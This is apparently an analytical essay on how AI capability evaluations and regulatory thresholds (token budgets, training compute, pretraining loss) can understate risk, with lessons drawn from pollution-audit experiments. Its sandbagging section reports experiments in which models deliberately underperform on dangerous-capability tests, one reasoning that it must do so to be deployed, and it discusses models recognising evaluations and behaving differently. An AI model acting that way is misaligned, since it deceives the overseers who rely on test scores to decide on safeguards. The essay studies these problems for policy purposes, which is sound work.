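The same model's score depends on how much it is allowed to do during the test. Agents work through a task in many steps, using tokens as they read files, run commands and correct mistakes. Testers set a token budget, and the attempt ends when the agent has used it up. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

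On its own narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. The newest models did better still with more than 100 million. Larger budgets also helped on other kinds of tasks. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, and The Decoder reports a gain of around 22% on a set of difficult academic questions with budgets of up to five million.

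A difference of eight percentage points could easily decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Extra attempts can make an even larger difference. A model that has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent try has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in 20. The better measure of risk depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer can run each piece of code and keep the one that works, so the higher figure is closer to the actual risk. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol 20 times may have no idea which answer is right.

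Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen subject, can also greatly raise a score when someone has suppressed the ability, as the results for RMU show. Giving filtered models access to documents has a similar effect. Testing with the best available tools, as OpenAI aims to do, therefore covers only part of what an attacker could do with a model's weights.

How much a larger budget raises a score depends on the test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results at different budgets on two security tests. On Cybench, which involves attacking systems, success rose with spending. On a defensive test that requires investigating security logs, success barely rose, because agents tended to spend the extra money on more searches after they had missed the important clue. Testers therefore can't correct a score from a low-budget test by adding a fixed number of points.

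#### Why nobody has to act in bad faith

AISI tests models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures how quickly their hacking ability is growing, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The limit keeps results comparable between models. Without it, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate its measure, the length of task a model can complete reliably. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but it understates the most a model can do. Even with the limit, two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, so the lack of harder tasks also made the test understate their ability.

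A tester also has to decide when to stop improving the prompts and tools. Suppose a model would score 60% at its full ability. It scores 50% after the first week of work, and each further week closes half the remaining gap, giving 55%, 57.5% and 58.75%. One team stops when a week adds less than three points and reports 57.5%. Another stops when a week adds less than two and reports 58.75%. If the cut-off is 58%, only the second team's score crosses it. Both rules are defensible, and both teams could have chosen theirs honestly before they started.

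In the earlier model of gaming, lowering a score always had some downside for the developer. Weak elicitation, however, saves money at first, since testers use less computing and finish sooner. Developers would therefore test too little even if scores had no consequences, as Anthropic did when it left out some basic techniques before October 2024. A threshold gives them less reason to notice and fix the problem. A team will look for a mistake after a surprisingly low score on a test the company wants to advertise, but it has less reason to look after a low score on a weapons test, and the release may be only a few days away.

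Weak testing does not harm calibration if it stays equally weak. If researchers had estimated the relationship between scores and risk with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and everyone kept using that budget, a score of 50 would keep roughly the same meaning. Its meaning changes when testers try less hard near a threshold. It also changes when newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones did, because the same limit then leaves more of their ability unmeasured. AISI's results suggest that this second change is already happening, and it can continue without any action by developers.

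In July 2025, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments. Agreeing in advance on the amount of elicitation effort would leave testers less freedom to stop at a convenient moment, but an amount that was generous in 2025 may be much too small for a model released a year later.

### Models that hold back

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes avoiding further oversight or intervention as a typical motive. In Lucas's terms, the model would then be one more party that adjusts to the policy. Even an honest developer with a generous testing budget could then report a score that was too low.

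Early work showed that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Under control instructions, the same model readily gave the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises their main finding as selective underperformance, meaning that frontier models did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities but kept their general performance. Unlearning aims for the same pattern. Because the researchers chose the goal and wrote the instruction, this is evidence about what a dishonest developer could do rather than about whether models would underperform without being told to.

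*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which nobody told the model to underperform. The researchers gave it the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. In one condition, they added that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse with that sentence than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, so the lower score seems to have been caused by the consequence of scoring high rather than by the difficulty of the questions.

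The experiment still depended on a goal the researchers supplied. An ordinary model may have no goal that depends on whether its developer releases it, in which case the threat would have no effect. The main uncertainty is how often models would deliberately underperform without a supplied goal, and experiments that supply one can't resolve it.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more realistic consequence. It gives the model the same harmless task in two conditions, once alone and once with a note presenting it as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The note says that the model has already answered ten questions correctly and that any model with more than ten correct answers will lose abilities that could help it sabotage research. Since only the note differs, a consistent gap in performance would measure the model's response to it. But the researchers had also instructed the model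 to underperform covertly on such tests, to find out whether their method could expose a model that does this. A high rate of underperformance would therefore be weak evidence of how models behave without that instruction.

Ordinary training might also lead a model to underperform without planning to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* suggests that models may learn in training that they are penalized for revealing harmful or advanced capabilities. Such a model could then do badly on a weapons test, and the developer might even have caused this by trying to make the model safer. This is only a hypothesis, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that a model schemes to protect its deployment.

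Small models sandbag clumsily. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes a pilot in which Llama-3-8B, told to underperform, put 58% of its answers on two of the lettered options, a pattern that is noticeable whatever the score. More capable models could probably spread their mistakes more naturally. If so, the gap between their scores and their ability would widen as ability grew, and scores would rise less with risk at the top of the range, where the thresholds are. Adding a fixed margin to every score would not correct that.

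Retraining of the kind Deeb and Roger used might also reveal that a model was holding back, since training it on some questions should make it more likely to answer others correctly. This would work less well for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover abilities such as programming, because training a model on some tasks really does teach it to do others, so a higher score wouldn't prove that it had been holding back.

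#### Knowing that it is a test

A model can respond to the consequences of a test only if it suspects that it is taking one. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco write in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that there is now direct evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations and sometimes work out their purpose. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but it makes good results harder to interpret because the model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

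In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations of this argument, it listed that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and be aware of evaluations more often, than it believed. These errors would reinforce each other, because a model that was good at hiding its awareness would also make tests of its covert capabilities less reliable.

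Gasser and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the carmaker had installed software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how the engine ran during the test. An AI developer could build a model that behaved differently when tested, and Gasser and colleagues argue that a model could also come to do so without any human directing it.

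They go further and write that models adapt directly to an evaluation while it is taking place. This seems overstated, because although a model can react to what it reads during a test, its weights don't normally change until someone trains it again. A developer that keeps its dangerous-capability tests out of training therefore removes much of the pressure on a model to adapt to them, though the model may still carry over what it has learned from similar tests.

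### When scores are too high

Developers have a commercial incentive to score well on most tests. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training data by mistake, and Meta reported similar contamination for Llama 2. As a result, some gains on public leaderboards reflected real improvement, while others mainly reflected familiarity with the questions. Developers can also inflate a ranking by picking the best of many private variants, as Meta could before it released Llama 4.

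Esposito and Zhang argue that leaks affect easy questions more than hard ones. Easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones under tighter control and fewer people see them. A contaminated test may therefore still separate strong models by their results on the hardest questions, even when the overall score is too high. Esposito and Zhang also expect private companies to spend too little on keeping tests valid, because a company that pays for a good test receives only part of the benefit.

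Scores can be too high without any leak. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model could therefore score 46% without knowing any biology, and a model that scores 30% after unlearning does worse than this trick. To measure knowledge more accurately, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273 questions.

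An inflated score on a weapons test may lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards, which inconvenience biologists and cost the company money. But a score that is too low may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Policymakers can't count on these errors to cancel out, because a developer can push different scores in different directions.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is a mild example. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 16 April 2026) reports that the model beat its predecessor and rival models from OpenAI and Google on a number of key benchmarks. In its announcement, Anthropic disclosed that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Because hacking and programming are closely related, one might have expected a company that wanted to advertise its model's coding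 to leave both alone. If a developer can hold back hacking ability while improving coding, its desire for high scores protects hacking evaluations less than it first appears to.

### What developers are known to have done

The Opus 4.7 announcement is also the clearest public case of a developer trying to lower one specific dangerous capability, and it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid an obligation. Anthropic disclosed the effort voluntarily. A week earlier, it had said it would restrict its more capable Mythos Preview and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first, and it released Opus 4.7 with safeguards. As late as July, its policy listed no cybersecurity threshold. Whether the effort was a real response depends on whether the training removed the skill or only made the model less likely to show it.

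Several frontier developers have said that they filter dangerous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a thorough filter from one that removed little more than the material closest to the tests. Companies have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed list of what they removed could help an attacker.

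The documented cases of weak elicitation show carelessness and tight limits on testing, not an intent to lower scores. Anthropic admitted gaps in its own elicitation, and AISI, which has no product to release, caps its testing budgets for scientific reasons. Sandbagging experiments show that a model can deliberately underperform because of a score's consequences when researchers give it a goal and a reason to do so. They don't show that a released model has stayed below a company's threshold by sandbagging.

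None of this evidence shows a developer lowering a score to escape an obligation. That is more reassuring for methods that outsiders could detect. Anyone with a few graphics processors can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a company that used unlearning to hide an ability in such a model would run a serious risk of exposure. With closed models, only the developer and the testers it invites could make the same check. Weak elicitation is even harder to expose, because it leaves no trace in the model. If a developer stopped a test at 10 million tokens when 50 million would have revealed more, the test log would look ordinary, and someone would have to run the longer test to discover that the model could score higher.

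## Limits on training compute and pretraining loss

Lawmakers have tied duties to training compute, the number of operations used in training, partly because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and leaves bills and logs, whereas a developer can stop a test early without leaving a trace. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10²⁶.

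For a language model, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. A developer chooses both figures before training begins, so it can choose them to keep a law from applying.

### Why size stood in for ability

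Most of those operations used to go into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2020 researchers had found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. In a simple version of the rule, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Models with lower error also tended to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although it was hard to predict which abilities would appear at which size. As long as companies built models in much the same way, a larger training run was a fairly good sign of a more capable model.

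In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that laws on frontier AI largely assume that scaling up pretraining leads to more capable models. That assumption was already in doubt in January 2025, when he wrote that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason for longer when used. The link between pretraining scale and capability was an estimate from one period of AI development. The Lucas critique implies that a law based on this link could weaken it by giving developers a reason to change how they build models, but developers already had many other reasons to do so.

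### How the link weakened

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main training stage after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in RL towards the total, so a developer can't lower the total by moving operations from pretraining to RL. But an operation used for RL can add much more ability than one used for more pretraining.

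Compute spent on reasoning when a model is used doesn't count towards its training compute. AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token budget can improve performance, but a model falls on the same side of a training-compute cut-off whatever its budget. Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a large model, then trains a smaller one on its outputs. If the first takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the second 3 × 10²⁵, the second may come close to the first on many tasks while staying well below California's threshold. Companies disclose too little about distillation for outsiders to tell how much of recent progress it explains.

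Even without any of these techniques, better methods get more ability out of each operation. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 could be matched with about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL) arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the effects of RL, longer reasoning and inference compute are hard to separate because all three increased within a few months of one another.

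On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, predicted that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing to slow its research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosures, reports his prediction.

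Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, may be exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks they probably exceeded the training compute threshold. SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained even one model above that threshold, so it probably still covers Anthropic. But if Kaplan is right, a new company could one day sell a frontier model without being subject to the law.

### How much of this did the laws cause?

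Laws with compute thresholds probably did very little to push developers toward reinforcement learning. It made models far more useful to paying customers, whereas the laws impose only light duties. The index also sped up in April 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and before California passed SB 53, which suggests that the laws were not the cause. The only US rule with a compute threshold then in force was an executive order that set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and mainly required reports to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

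The companies' scores on the index also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. The two companies faced the same laws, so an attempt to avoid those laws wouldn't easily explain a gap of a year or more.

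SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and by February OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve much faster. One would expect the opposite from a company trying to keep its training runs small, though better methods may account for much of the improvement.

None of this rules out avoidance by smaller developers or by companies with a model just over a line. The usual test is to look for bunching just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Epoch AI's public database of AI models, which includes estimates of training compute, is the obvious place to start, but there seems to be no published test for bunching at either line. The apparent lack of a test isn't evidence for or against avoidance.

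Outsiders would have trouble running such a test because companies rarely publish the real figures, so they would have to use estimates. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, about half of the models just under a threshold will appear to be above it. The errors can also be large. The commenter who discussed the largest Claude models had put the Opus 4 series at around 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish's disclosure led him to consider a figure a quarter of that size. A regulator with the exact figures could get much better results, but would still have only a few models a year near each threshold.

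McCandlish's statement is slight evidence that Anthropic was not deliberately staying under the threshold. He said that many of the models had used considerably less than 10²⁶, whereas a company avoiding the threshold would tend to stop just short of it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also been calling since June for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵, which a company relying on staying under the current one would be unlikely to request.

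Developers may gain more reason to stay below the threshold, though. In 2023, a developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would eventually have had to accept a worse model. If staying below means giving up less performance, even lighter obligations become worth avoiding.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

If training compute no longer indicates ability, one alternative is to measure the result of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss for this.

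A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, over text it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 4, or about 0.95. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.6, equivalent to a choice among 2.6 equally likely tokens at each step.

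In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) regards pretraining as the source of the general intelligence that other methods mostly harness. He argues that perplexity could therefore help developers compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity can keep falling after models get every question on a benchmark right and the benchmark stops being useful. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

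*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to get worse. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One milestone could be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He didn't say where the first limit should be, and several OpenAI staff soon stressed that this was not yet a specific proposal.

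#### What the published losses show

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

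The difference between the old and recent rates matters a great deal for a limit. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach Pachocki's window in about 2.5 to 4 months, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 years at the old rate.

But neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities sped up at the same time. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could get better at this with little change in its loss, which would raise its scores on both indices. If this hypothesis is right, loss and the indices measure partly different things, so neither can substitute for the other.

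There are more ordinary explanations for the sharp fall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This fits the bend in the line around March 2026, when OpenAI released a model that its president had described in similar terms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the set of test text is small. Anthropic's loss, published on 4 December, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

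### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the publication of loss data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would have three drawbacks. First, it leaves out RL. The figures below come from his post, as 机器之心 reports them. The index is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The two companies' loss figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

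| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

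GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, Anthropic gained less than five points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A limit works only if the models it permits lack the dangerous ability, so it has to cap the most a model can do.

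The table also partly supports Pachocki. Over longer periods, loss falls as ability rises, and the most capable models have much lower losses than their predecessors. The main question is whether RL can replace better pretraining or works best on top of it. A cap on pretraining will hardly slow progress if RL can add 20 points to any base model, but if each base model limits how much RL can improve it, the cap will slow progress once developers reach that limit.

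There is little evidence on how far RL can substitute for pretraining. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much RL could improve one generation of base model, but not the limit of what RL can do. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on one test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, RL's gains are narrower than the main index implies, and RL is a less complete substitute for pretraining.

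#### A measure that nobody sells

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse. 机器之心 lists some of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. A developer could also let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has seen. These changes could raise the loss without making the model weaker after RL. Developers might also make them innocently, because they think they are the best way to prepare a model for RL.

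*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a cruder example. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but a much smaller change would still matter. Suppose that at one position in every 200, a model gives the correct token only a thousandth of the probability it could have given. This adds ln(1000)/200, or about 0.035, to the average loss, which is more than two and a half months' improvement at the recent rate of progress.

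In the earlier example of a developer near a threshold, the developer lost more with every point it hid. Customers don't buy models for their pretraining loss, so a developer could lose almost nothing by making that figure look worse. Kaplan argues that it is harder to make a general capability index look worse, because the company must either damage its product or lie about it. This seems right for general ability, but the deterrent is weaker for biology scores, which few customers care about.

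Even if every company reports honestly, their average losses per token aren't directly comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. If a model's total surprise over a passage is 100, the average is 1.0 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.71 when it is split into 140, though the predictions are the same. A common limit that ignored this difference would therefore restrict Anthropic first, which is one reason to read its objections with some care. As OpenAI staff pointed out, the difference isn't hard to adjust for. Companies could, for instance, measure loss per character on a shared set of text.

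#### Pressure towards riskier training

The third objection is that developers would respond to a pretraining cap by putting much heavier RL on smaller base models, or even by moving ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan expects this response and thinks it could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score rather than do the task properly.

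Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit where lower scores are better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it might be in a test and could have behaved better for that reason.

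Another gap in the argument is that the four models differ mainly in their base, whereas a limit would also change how much RL each base received. To show that heavy RL on a small base is riskier, Anthropic would need to vary the amount of RL while holding the base fixed. The comparison does suggest that better pretraining isn't dangerous in itself, but Pachocki is mostly concerned about losing the ability to monitor models. Kaplan concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, but he expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well, and still considers unlimited RL under a pretraining cap the greater risk.

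### The case for an imperfect limit

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these weaknesses but still favour a limit. They assume a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and they think a competent third party could supervise it. Auditors would read the training code and inspect the data for tricks. They might also train the model a little further to recover predictions the company suppressed, just as retraining exposed knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Egregious gaming would probably be discovered, and the companies could then amend the standard.

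Larsen and colleagues are less confident about subtle cases. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, for which ordinary loss is not a natural measure, or add data that worsens predictions in a way that is hard to reverse. An auditor would then have to decide whether the company had cheated or changed its method for good reasons. Even so, a rule that stops only the obvious tricks could slow development more than having no rule would. An imperfect limit would be worse than nothing only if it crowded out better ones, and Larsen and colleagues think a first working standard would more likely make further limits easier to add.

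They worry more about the progress that would accumulate while the limit was in force. Researchers would keep discovering better ways to pretrain models, and companies would save the discoveries until they could use them. If the limit ended or one company broke it, loss could fall very quickly. If a limit lasted a year and research continued at a pace that would lower loss by 0.156 a year, the first unrestricted training run could lower it by as much as seven years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Someone could also steal the methods and use them outside the agreement.

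If gw's reading of OpenAI's history is correct, something like this has already happened. OpenAI's loss barely moved for two years while its researchers kept working, then dropped steeply within months. Technical trouble caused the plateau rather than a rule, but the episode shows why a graph of finished models can stay flat while researchers make progress that later models can use.

Accumulated progress doesn't by itself make a delay pointless. Larsen and colleagues point out that the delay is a net loss only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. Society might use a year to build better monitoring, and it might lift the limit gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised the same concern about accumulated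 progress.

If companies keep improving their products through reinforcement learning (RL), less unused progress builds up, but the limit could also become weaker because ability keeps rising. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter models without crossing the cap.

Kaplan doesn't oppose limits as such. Faisal describes Kaplan's alternative as combining a capability index measured after RL, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Substitution between pretraining and RL would then matter less, because the index counts gains from both. But a company could still lower its score on the index by eliciting its model's capabilities weakly, and the measure of research speed would rely on estimates like those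 that put Anthropic so close to its own threshold in August.

### What would settle the argument

In most cases from other fields, a rule had been in effect for years before researchers worked out how people had adjusted to it. Here, both sides predicted the adjustment within two weeks of the proposal, before any limit existed. The prediction could be wrong, but the data to check it would not be hard to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published losses from before any limit, which is a much better baseline than anyone has for biology tests.

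| Measure | Result that would support the critics | Result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training compute spent on RL | Rises faster at companies under the limit than at others | Follows the same trend at both |
| Capability index while loss is at the limit | Keeps rising at its earlier pace | Slows down within a generation or two |
| Loss after auditors briefly retrain the model | Falls well below the reported figure | Stays close to the reported figure |
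| Loss after the limit ends | Drops sharply in the first new training run | Resumes its earlier rate of decline |

The first two rows test for substitution, the third for gaming and the fourth for accumulated progress. RL was already becoming more important without a limit, so an increase would prove little without a comparison to companies that haven't signed up. But there may be no good comparison group if every frontier developer signs up, or if those that refuse differ in other ways. Companies would also have to disclose how they divide their compute between pretraining and RL, which they have been more reluctant to publish than loss.

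A small trial may already be under way. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment research. If records showed that much of the computing power freed by the delay had gone into RL for existing models, that would be early evidence of substitution. Six weeks is too short for the capability index to show much, and only Anthropic and any evaluators it admits could see how the computing power was used.

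## Rules meant to keep scores informative

When one company runs a test, reports the result and bears the obligations that follow, it has several chances to lower the score. Most proposed remedies either give one of those roles to someone else or reduce the burden that a high score brings. Economists have tried the first approach in a large randomised experiment, though on factories rather than AI companies.

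### Who chooses and pays the tester

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than the measurements it required, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over an inaccurate report.

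Duflo and her co-authors put about half of 473 plants under a new auditing system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, nearly double what the other plants paid. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

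Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut such reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

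The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being lenient.

A similar rule for AI might have a public body assign testers, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would stop developers from eliciting a model's abilities weakly or reporting results selectively. The fees would be small for a frontier company, but few people have the skills to run the tests, and everyone who gets access to an unreleased model adds to the security risk. Paying testers for accuracy would also be harder than it is with chimney emissions, which a second team can measure with the same instrument. Two honest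 teams can get different scores from the same AI model. If testers earned more for agreeing with each other, they might all use the standard method and miss the same abilities.

Automating measurement can also help. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied China's switch to automatic air monitors, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings. They compared readings from just before and just after each switch, when there was no particular reason for actual pollution to change. Reported levels of particulate pollution rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher.

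For AI, the equivalent would be test software that records the token budget, number of attempts and settings, and sends them directly to a regulator. The regulator could then see that a test had stopped at 10 million tokens and ask for a longer one, but couldn't tell from the record whether the prompts were any good.

### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Gujarat's ordinary audits were scheduled in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls only on the day of the audit. The unannounced rechecks made this harder. An AI tester can likewise keep the questions secret or write new ones for each model. A developer who hasn't seen the questions can't remove only the material they cover. Secrecy does much less to stop a developer from making the model unlearn a whole subject, and nothing to prevent weak elicitation if the developer still runs the test.

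Using several tests makes narrow gaming harder. In the worked model, a developer near the threshold would hide up to ten points to avoid the obligation. If a high score on any of four tests triggers the obligation, and the developer has to game each test separately, gaming takes four times as much effort and the developer would hide at most five points. A regulator could get the same result by announcing four possible tests and picking one at random after training, because gaming any one of them would then have only a quarter of the value. But a developer that weakens elicitation lowers all four scores with one decision, so extra tests do little to prevent this.

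When tests are secret, outside scientists can't check whether the questions are sensible, and a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can still see the questions when testers use them. Good replacement tests are also hard to write. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. Early language models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. After testing Claude Mythos 5, METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone.

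### How much weight to give a score

A regulator who can't prevent gaming can rely less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse decisions in which people manipulate a measure more when more depends on it. In a simple version of their model, a regulator estimates risk by giving the score a weight β, and developers change their scores in proportion to that weight:

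score = risk + β × g

where g is how readily a developer games the test. The direction of the gaming doesn't affect the result, because the regulator can correct for its average. The trouble is that developers differ. If risk and g each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error in the regulator's estimate is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

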